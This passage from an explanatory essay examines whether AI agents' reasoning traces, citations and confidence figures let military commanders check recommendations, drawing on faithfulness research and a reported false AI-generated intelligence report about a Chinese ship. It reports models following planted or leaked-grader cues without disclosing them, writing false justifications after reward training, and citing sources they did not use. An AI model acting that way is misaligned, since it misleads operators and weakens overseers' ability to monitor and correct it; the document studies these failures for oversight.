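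Perry's ranking of models is less useful. It uses test results from 2024 for older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and it doesn't include Claude. It also has no results for control, the part of his framework that covers understanding, because he found no suitable measures of transparency or accountability.

Perry writes that leaders must understand "not only what a system recommends, but why". But he also argues that officers' accounts of their own decisions are often rationalisations, and that stopping to question a model in the middle of a fight could be fatal. He thinks commanders in fast operations should trust a model that others have vetted, and examine its reasoning after the mission. This argument is strong when someone has seconds to intercept a missile, but weaker when a commander has an hour before striking a building, because a review after the mission can't undo the strike.

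Perry also asks why an officer shouldn't trust a language model that has proved itself, as a pilot trusts an autopilot. A good record justifies trust in a model. But in the example of 100 recommendations, an operator who knew the system was right 80% of the time would need more than that to find the 20 wrong ones.

To fill the gap in his data, Perry proposes a Transparency Evaluation Score, which might combine users' satisfaction with explanations, how clearly a system shows what influenced its output, and how often it makes things up. Until such a score exists, he wants commanders to ask themselves whether they can understand why a model recommended a course of action. Both the satisfaction ratings and the commander's answer depend on people's own sense of how well they understand, which the illusion of explanatory depth makes unreliable. Asking the commander what would have changed the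 recommendation would be a better test.

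## Do a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer?

A commander who has to say what would have changed the command-post designation will probably look at the agent's stated reasons. The agent cited radio transmissions and parked vehicles, so the commander might conclude that it wouldn't have designated the building without them. That is true only if the transmissions and vehicles led to the designation. If an analyst's question had suggested a command post and the agent would have agreed on much weaker evidence, the commander's conclusion is wrong.

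### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

A faithful explanation matches the factors that produced the answer, while a plausible one convinces its reader. Neither quality makes the answer correct. Suppose the agent designates the building as a headquarters because of its antenna masts and cites them in its rationale, but the masts belong to a telephone company. The explanation is faithful even though the designation is wrong. An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a correct designation. Suppose the building is a headquarters, but the analyst's wording led the agent to designate it, and the rationale mentions only the masts. The commander makes the right decision this time, but may then trust the agent to interpret masts in the next town.

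*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for a chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace) to be faithful. The answer must depend on the stated reasons. If replacing a reason with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged, that reason is irrelevant. The trace must also include every factor that affected the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation. The paper also requires the reasoning to be sound, but it is clearer to treat soundness separately, because a model can faithfully state a bad reason.

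In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to work out the perimeter without noting the change. The final answer is correct, but a reader who followed the written steps would have got a different one. The model must have got the 13 from some computation that the text doesn't show.

Researchers can only partly read a model's internal computations, so most tests of faithfulness change the model's input or reasoning trace and measure the effect on the answer.

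### Planting a cue

In the best-known early test, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* illustrates the effect with a question about Australia's capital that lists Sydney as option A. After examples whose answer was always A, a model might choose Sydney and justify the choice by citing the city's fame.

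In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to models trained to generate long reasoning traces. They planted six kinds of cue in questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

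Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions from the same two sources. For each question and each kind of cue, the test had four steps:

1. The model answered the question without a cue.
2. It answered the same question with a cue that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Young kept the case if the answer had changed to the cued option.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace openly relied on the cue.

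The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the cue) / (all answers changed by the cue)

Across all models, the acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, or 7,161 of 10,276 cases. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost unrelated to its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that this is because his cues were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may also have changed since the earlier test.

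The way researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment can matter more than the choice of model. Young also scored the cases with a keyword search, and used a panel of three language models where the search found nothing:

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
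| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue is the closest to an analyst's suggestion, and it produced the largest disagreement between the keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion and then give other reasons for the same answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless readers know the rule used to classify the traces.

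Anthropic had stated in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, that newer Claude models hardly followed such cues, which would make the test uninformative. An undated forum post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes this. Its author used an automated research program developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to test thirty models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All of them followed wrong cues in some cases. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it in their reasoning. However, the author could obtain only summaries of the newest models' reasoning traces, which may have left out some mentions. The author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

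All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong cue than a correct one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after Young removed questions that the models sometimes got right on another try without help. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Its traces acknowledged harmful cues 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An operator is therefore least likely to hear about a suggestion when it was right. Leaving out a correct suggestion does less immediate damage, but it makes the agent seem better at working things out for itself than it is.

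One case in the post resembles what a commander might face. DeepSeek-R1 received a question about a mentally competent patient who refuses insulin, along with leaked grading code that marked B as correct. In its trace, the model argues at length for C, which is to respect her refusal. It returns several times to the fact that the code marks B as correct, but settles on C. The model then answered B, which is to seek a court-appointed guardian. Its explanation to the user defends this as a prudent safeguard for an isolated patient and doesn't mention the code. Someone who read only the explanation would see an orderly ethical argument for an answer that the model had repeatedly rejected in its trace.

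### Asking the same question in reverse

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might behave differently on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models without planted cues. It used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction. Each model received each question ten times.

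Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, on the correct grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

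Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it generated a reasoning trace first, 0.04%. These last two rates can't be compared directly with the far worse ones that Chen and colleagues found for the same models. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where they knew that a cue had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the many on which nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

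Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, in which case some of the contradictory traces may match how the model reached its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence favours justification after the fact. The models often systematically altered the facts for one version of a question while keeping them the same for the other. Part of the lean towards yes or no was also detectable in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

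### Cutting and editing the trace

Another kind of test changes the trace but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic collected traces from a language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gave the same answer without the trace, the trace probably had little effect on the answer.

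The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's traces. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures in its trace and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. This change in the answer is good evidence that the model had used the written calculation.

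The full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Without a trace, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions and 28% of the algebra problems right. With a trace, its score on the algebra problems rose to 43%.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models tended to produce less faithful traces on the same tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned whether this would hold for models from other developers, since the result came from a single family. The result is also hard to interpret, since a capable model may give the same answer without a trace simply because the question is easy for it, and the trace may still correctly describe why the answer is right. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that a trace can be faithful even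 if the model didn't use it to reach the answer, and that a trace the model did use may be incomplete.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the cutting test on two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and combined it with readings of the models' internal activity. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the models settled on an answer early but kept generating text that read like deliberation. On difficult science questions, the reasoning seemed genuine. Stopping the models once they had settled shortened their output by up to 80% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

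### Agents that work in several steps

These tests mostly use single questions with a known answer. An agent that searches databases takes many steps, and its stated reasons can stop matching its actions at any step. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this with agents that play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator that calculates a reference action for every decision. Wang examined separately whether an agent's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches its conclusion.

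About a third of the Claude Haiku errors that Wang could interpret came from misapplied rules. The agent had estimated the relevant quantities correctly and restated its own rule, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. In 99.5% of these cases it erred on the side of caution. When Wang instructed it to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions with such an error fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. An attentive reader could catch this type of error from the text, because the stated reasons don't support the conclusion. It is unclear whether an agent would err the same way in a military task, or what "caution" would mean there, since it could mean taking care not to miss a command post or taking care not to strike a house.

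How models assess documents matters more directly for intelligence work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models weigh sources that describe their methods differently. Four models gave more weight to a source that sounded methodical, but they scored sources with impossible statistics within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. Generating a trace before answering didn't correct this, and the preference was present before the trace began. If the same holds for intelligence reports, an agent may favour signals summary 0417 because it reads like a careful report, while discussing radio patterns in its trace.

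Developers have tried to make agents more reliable by sampling several traces or having another model criticise them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues that these methods don't check whether each step is supported by the evidence the agent had at that moment. An unsupported belief can pass every check if it appears in several traces. For example, the vehicles in the courtyard might be treated as military in all five traces because that word was used in the search request.

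### Why stated reasons differ from the process

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes between traces that justify an answer the model had already reached and traces whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. The ways developers train and deploy language models help to explain both.

Training often rewards a correct final answer, which does not directly encourage a complete trace. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by rewarding models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to use the cues, but their traces mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained false arguments for the wrong answer instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

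Developers also train models to produce text that human raters like, and people tend to like agreement. Young cites research in which five leading assistants consistently moved towards answers the user had suggested. This training can't be the whole explanation, because Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictory answers in 3.25% of pairs for a version of Meta's Llama that had not gone through it, compared with 2.09% for a related version that had.

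Much of a model's computation also happens outside the text it writes. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University compare a language model to a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, and can write down one word before each loss. The words help the person continue, but they don't record the thinking between them. Before producing each word, a model also runs many computations in parallel, while prose has to present steps one after another. Barez and colleagues mention a study which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using an approximate lookup alongside ordinary addition.

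More information disappears between the trace and the text that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the traces and the final answers of the same 12 models in 10,506 cases where the answer matched a misleading cue:

| Where the text mentioned the cue | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

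In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the cue in its answer, although 93% of its traces did. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, some as common as "source" and "evaluation", so a long trace could match by accident. The method also misses paraphrases. These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but the gap is too large and one-sided for them to fully explain it. An operator who sees only the answer would miss many of the influences that the trace reveals, and a summary of the trace could also omit some of them.

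A rationale that the model writes after the designation exists, such as the three sentences on the commander's screen, would always fail the cutting test. The rationale can still be faithful if the model draws on the trace, but judging by Young's figures, it may leave out the awkward parts of the trace.

### When a trace is still informative

Several researchers think these results have led people to dismiss traces too quickly. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin's study rejects the simple idea that the question affects the answer only through the trace. Even if that idea is false, the trace can still largely determine the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are not fully faithful. Young cites this argument and thinks his own data support it, because the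 traces contained so much that the answers omitted.

The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps, because the intermediate results it needs then have to be in the trace. Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems are examples, as are the harder questions in *Reasoning Theater*. Lanham and colleagues also tested whether something other than the trace's content was helping. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so the model apparently wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words. But this was a 2023 model, and Palod and colleagues cite later experiments in which traces with no meaning to a human reader still led to correct answers.

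*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow a model's reasoning trace (legibility) and whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output (coverage). A staff officer could look for errors in a legible trace with good coverage even if it didn't exactly match the model's internal process.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to the planted-cue test itself, arguing that a cue can shape the written steps without being named in them. An analyst's suggestion might lead the agent to search for radio intercepts first, and the trace might then accurately describe how the intercepts led to the designation without mentioning the suggestion. For some models, according to Exame, more than half of the explanations that failed the planted-cue test passed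 other measures of faithfulness. So a missing mention doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. But the commander would still want to know that the suggestion had steered the search, because nobody had looked as hard for evidence of a telephone exchange.

Models trained to generate long traces also seem easier to monitor than models without this training. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scores models on monitorability, which is roughly how useful their traces are to someone checking the model. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Exame also describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model checking records of another model's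 actions missed more violations when it also received the full trace. In other tests, traces helped to reveal problems that the actions alone did not.

### What this means for a planning or intelligence problem

No published experiment has tested faithfulness on a fielded military system, so applying research findings to one involves some guesswork. The evidence suggests that reasoning traces will be more useful for some staff problems than others. For example, an agent planning a supply route across three rivers, with limits on fuel, bridge loads and daylight, would probably have to write out distances and totals to get a workable answer. A logistics officer could check these figures, and an error in one of them would probably affect the plan.

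Deciding whether a building looks like a headquarters may be more like the recall questions. The model could settle on "command post" as soon as its input contains antenna masts and radio traffic, then generate several paragraphs comparing the alternatives. Those paragraphs could include a good point about telephone exchanges and still have had no chance of changing the designation.

An army could test how easily its agent follows suggestions by running the planted-cue test on the command-post case. Suppose testers ask the agent 50 times, "What is the building on the northern edge of the town used for?" They then ask another 50 times, with the same databases, "We think the building on the northern edge is a command post. Can you confirm?" The agent designates the building as a command post 20 times with the neutral question and 38 times with the leading one. Assuming the leading question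 never stopped the agent from making a designation it would otherwise have made, it accounts for about 18 of the 38 designations.

The testers would then read the 38 rationales. If only three mention the analyst's suspicion, the agent failed to disclose the suspicion's influence in at least about 15 cases. The testers can't tell which cases, because the agent would have made some of the 38 designations anyway and all the rationales may cite the same masts and transmissions. They should also try a question that suggests a telephone exchange, to see whether it sways the agent as much in the other direction. If possible, they should use past cases in which the army later learned what the building was.

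An influence of this kind is dangerous because it looks like confirmation. The analyst suspects a command post, the agent agrees and gives reasons, and the commander believes that two separate assessments support the same conclusion, although the agent's partly repeats the analyst's. The commander can discover this without a faithful explanation if the software displays the analyst's original question beside the designation. This would be a simple safeguard, but it works only for influences that someone has thought to display, and it would not reveal the agent's bias toward a methodical-sounding report.

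An unfaithful rationale can still contain true and useful statements. Vehicles with antenna masts may have parked in the courtyard on three consecutive nights even if that didn't influence the agent's answer. The commander can treat each stated reason as a claim about the building and check it against the imagery report. This can show whether the stated evidence is sound, but it can't reveal a factor that the rationale leaves out.

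## Do source citations let an operator check the claim?

Source citations can help a commander find the evidence needed to check the agent's stated reasons. The command-post screen lists signals summary 0417 and imagery report 2280, and someone on the staff can open both and see whether they match the rationale. The staff don't need to understand how the model works to do this, so citations could be the most useful part of the explanation. That depends on how the software attached them and on whether anyone can and does open them.

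### How a model attaches citations

Most systems that cite documents retrieve them before the model writes. The software converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A retrieval system scores passages mainly on whether they are about the same subject as the question. It puts the highest-scoring ones into the model's input, each with a label, and the model generates labels along with its sentences. An intercept reporting that the battalion headquarters has left the northern edge of town could score almost as high as one that places it there.

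In other systems, the model writes an answer first, and a program then splits it into claims and searches for a document to support each one. RARR, which researchers at Google described in 2022, works this way and also revises the answer where the documents contradict it. A citation added afterwards can be good evidence for the claim, but it can't be the reason the model first made it.

Developers can also restrict which citations a model can produce. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, splits documents into short passages and copies the cited passage from the document. The model therefore can't invent a quotation, but it can still cite a real passage for a claim that the passage doesn't support.

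A citation can fail in four ways, so an operator has four questions to ask about it:

- Does the source exist? Someone can search the database for signals summary 0417.
- Does it support the sentence? Someone has to read the summary and compare it with the claim about radio transmissions.
- Did the model use it? Reading the summary can't settle this.
- Is the source reliable? The summary may say exactly what the agent claims and still be mistaken.

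### Whether the source exists and supports the sentence

Language models without a search tool have often invented references, and adding a search tool doesn't always prevent this. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Grok 3 did worst, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. An invented reference is at least easy to catch, because the link doesn't open.

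It takes longer to find a real source that doesn't support the sentence. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang measured this in 2023, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They had people examine answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and calculated two proportions:

citation recall = (sentences fully supported by their citations) / (sentences that need support)

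citation precision = (citations that support their sentence) / (all citations)

On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. The answers that people found more useful tended to have worse citations. The engines are now obsolete, but the two measures are still useful because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the signals summary supports the sentence about transmissions and the imagery report supports the one about vehicles. Precision on the command-post screen is then 100%, but recall is only 67%, because no cited source supports the sentence that civilian lives depend on, "There is no sign of civilian use".

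*SourceCheckup*, a framework that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2025, automated this kind of check for medical questions. A language model split each answer into statements and judged whether the cited sources supported them. The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and had doctors check a sample of the judgments. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search performed best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

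Those last two figures suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were. So a staff officer who finds one unsupported statement has good reason to check all the others in that answer. If the first statement is supported, the rest are somewhat more likely to be, but the officer can't assume it.

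Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, still get citations wrong. *DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit of search engines and research agents by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. The agents often cited more thoroughly than ordinary search tools but made many unsupported statements. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits, and the newer models may well do better. None of the audits covered military documents, for which the error rate could be higher or lower. An intelligence database has fewer dead links than the web, but its reports are terse, full of abbreviations and hard for a general-purpose model to interpret.

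### Whether the model used the source

A citation can support a sentence without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Jonas Wallat and colleagues call such a citation correct but unfaithful. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means retrieving documents before writing. The researchers suspected that models sometimes answer from what they learned in training and then search the retrieved documents for something that matches.

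To test this, the researchers took statements a model had generated, inserted them into documents that had played no part in the answer, and ran the model again. If the model then cited one of these documents, it was probably matching text to a conclusion it would have reached anyway. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. This is a rough upper figure, because citing a document that now contains the statement isn't obviously a mistake, and the model may have drawn on it the second time.

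A more direct approach is to remove documents and see what changes:

effect of d = P(designation | all documents) − P(designation | all documents except d)

*ContextCite*, a 2024 method from researchers at MIT, does something similar with many random combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage contributed. An army could run a simple version on the command-post case. Suppose the agent designates the building in 40 of 50 runs with everything it retrieved. Without the imagery report, it does so in 15. The rationale cited the signals summary, but removing it only lowers the number to 39, a difference that could easily be chance. Without a prisoner's statement that the rationale never mentioned, the number falls to 20.

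This test can mislead if two documents contain the same information, because removing either one alone may change nothing. It also takes several times as much computing, so staff would be more likely to use it to evaluate an agent before an operation than during one.

If the screen doesn't show that the prisoner's statement mattered, a commander has no reason to ask who the prisoner was or whether he was lying, even when making a separate assessment from the two cited reports. A log of the retrieved documents would at least show that the agent had received the statement.

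### Whether the source is reliable

NATO members already grade intelligence with a two-character code. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true, while F6 means that neither the source nor the information can be judged. A citation could show the commander this grade, provided the software copies it from the original report. If the model generates its own grade, the commander has another claim to check. That grade could also have a poor basis, because in the experiments on how models weigh sources, a methodical tone influenced the models more than valid statistics did.

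Counting citations can't replace a grade, because several reports can repeat one original. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Language models make the problem worse when their output enters the database, because another agent can then retrieve a machine-written report and cite it correctly.

### Do people open the sources?

The best evidence on whether people check citations comes from civilians. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Most of these people had little at stake and so little reason to check a source, unlike an officer about to approve a strike.

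Professionals may still not check the cited sources. *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, relays concerns among intelligence sources about analysts who depend too heavily on AI answers without checking the underlying information. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that several sources said younger analysts were more likely to do so. These are impressions rather than measurements of how often analysts check. Checking also takes time that an operator may not have, and the mere presence of citations can change how much people rely on an answer.

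### The Chinese ship

Both articles retell a case that CNN made public on September 18, 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

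According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting that mentioned the ship's manifest. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

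Four people familiar with the episode said the military prepared to intercept the ship, according to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that follows CNN's wording closely. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two people said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the analyst's report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. One source called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

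The whole account rests on unnamed sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which tool the analyst used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. It is also unknown whether the chatbot gave citations or the finished report listed any. Many outlets have carried the story, but they all rely on CNN, so their coverage adds no further evidence.

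The retellings also disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the open-source and secret material. In most of them the chatbot did, but in the Indian Express version the analyst fed it the mixture. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, the software may have kept a log of what it found, and the analyst may never have read the documents. If the analyst supplied the material, they already had what they needed to check the answer.

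Either way, the analyst knew that the identification came from a chatbot. The people preparing to board the ship apparently did not, since officials learned of it only when they looked more closely. The claim's origin probably became hidden when the analyst used AI a second time, after which what had been a chatbot's answer on one person's screen appeared in a standard intelligence report. Military officials trust such reports because they expect an analyst to have examined the evidence. The report may have contained a note about AI that nobody noticed, but no account mentions one.

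Citations alone might not have prevented this. The manifest and the intercepts presumably existed, and a report that cited both would have looked well sourced to anyone who didn't open them. The error was apparently in inferring nuclear components from these documents, so a reader had to compare the documents with the conclusion to find it. The Indian Express says more experienced analysts did this, while other accounts mention only officials. In both versions, people caught the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report, but only after the military had started to act on it.

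The false report could also have misled other software. An agent searching the military's files that week for ships with nuclear cargo might have relied on the report and cited it accurately. The citation would have passed every test except reliability, and a commander who checked it would have found a properly formatted intelligence report. It is not publicly known whether anyone withdrew the report or marked it as false.

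### What intelligence sourcing rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, is intended to let readers of finished US intelligence analysis judge where a claim comes from. The current version, from 2015, provides for three kinds of sourcing information. Source reference citations, usually in endnotes, identify the reporting behind the analysis. Source descriptors are short notes on what might affect a source's quality, such as its access to the information or a possible bias. A source summary statement assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies those most important to the conclusions.

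This is much more than the command-post screen shows. The commander might learn from a descriptor for signals summary 0417 that the intercept was partial and two days old, and from a summary statement that the designation depends mainly on imagery and that nobody has independent information about civilians in the building. A companion directive, 203, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments.

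It is unclear whether the directive applied to the ship report, because it covers analytic products of the intelligence community and the news accounts don't specify what kind of report the analyst at a military command wrote. Even if it did apply, it would leave a gap. The directive was written for analysts who draw their own conclusions from sources such as an intercept or an informant. A chatbot that combines an intercept with a manifest and infers what the cargo is does part of the analyst's job. An analyst who thinks of the chatbot as a writing aid would list the intercept and the manifest as sources and leave out the chatbot, as they would a spreadsheet. The endnotes could then be complete and correct without showing that the chatbot made the most important inference in the report.

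Disclosing that step would be simple. The report could state that a language model had identified the cargo, name the tool and the date, and record whether a person had confirmed the identification from the original documents. The analyst would keep the query and the retrieved passages for anyone who asked. A general label such as "prepared with AI assistance" would be much less useful, because it would also apply to a report in which software had only corrected the spelling. As AI use spreads, readers would see the label on almost everything and stop noticing it.

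Officials told CNN that no single set of standards governs how the US government verifies information from these tools, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules. A reader therefore can't tell from a report's format what checks it has been through. Tools that add citations have been available to US analysts for some time. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a CIA system that thousands of analysts used to produce annotated summaries of open-source material. Analysts can follow its annotations fairly easily because the sources are unclassified, but citations to signals intelligence are harder to follow.

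### Sources that an operator may not open

To open a secret document, a reader needs both a security clearance and a work-related need for the information. Some material is also compartmented, meaning that only individually approved people can see it. Signals intelligence is often compartmented because revealing what a service has intercepted may reveal how it did so. A widely distributed report may therefore summarise an intercept and cite it by a serial number that most of its readers can't look up. In coalition operations, a Dutch officer may also be unable to open an American source.

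A citation is less useful to a commander who can't open the source. If signals summary 0417 is in a compartment that the commander can't enter, the link proves at most that a document with that number exists. The commander can't tell whether the document supports the sentence, because the citation looks the same on the screen either way. The citation may also be more persuasive because the document is secret.

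An agent's designers have to choose whose permissions it uses. If it can retrieve only what the commander is allowed to read, the commander can open every citation, but the agent may miss an intercept showing that the headquarters has moved. If it has wider access, its answer may be better, but the commander can't check all of it and may learn something they aren't cleared to know. Fortune mentioned a related concern in 2024, that models might contain sensitive personal data that officers aren't authorised to see.

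Intelligence services already have partial remedies. One is the tear line, a section of a report that the author has rewritten at a lower classification so that more people can read it. The rewritten section must be accurate, so if a language model writes it, someone with access to the original has to compare the two. Another remedy is to have a cleared analyst read the source for the commander. The analyst would have to confirm something specific, for instance that summary 0417 places a battalion headquarters in this building and not just in the town. A note on the screen could then give the analyst's name, the sentence they checked and the time of the check. The commander would still be taking the analyst's word for it, but the analyst would have read the document, and the commander could telephone them.

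## Do confidence statements tell an operator how likely the model is to be wrong?

A commander who can't open signals summary 0417 still sees "Confidence: 85%", the only item on the screen that directly concerns the chance of error. Its usefulness depends on how often designations marked 85% turn out to be right, and on whether wrong designations tend to get lower figures.

### Calibration and its limits

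A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the claims it states at 90% are true. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, and the other two terms are the bin's share of correct claims and its average stated confidence. Suppose a model states 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 are right. The gap is 20 points, and because all the claims are in one bin, the ECE is 0.20. If the model also states 100 claims at 60% and 60 of those are right, the overall ECE falls to 0.10, but the claims at 90% are as unreliable as before. An operator who acts mainly on high-confidence claims therefore needs to know the gap for the 90% bin.

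A calibrated model can still fail to separate its good answers from its bad ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't tell from its stated confidence which answers are wrong. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar real case. GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in all its answers to a set of school maths problems and got 93.6% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, even though its wrong answers had the same stated confidence as its right ones.

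Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence figures separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

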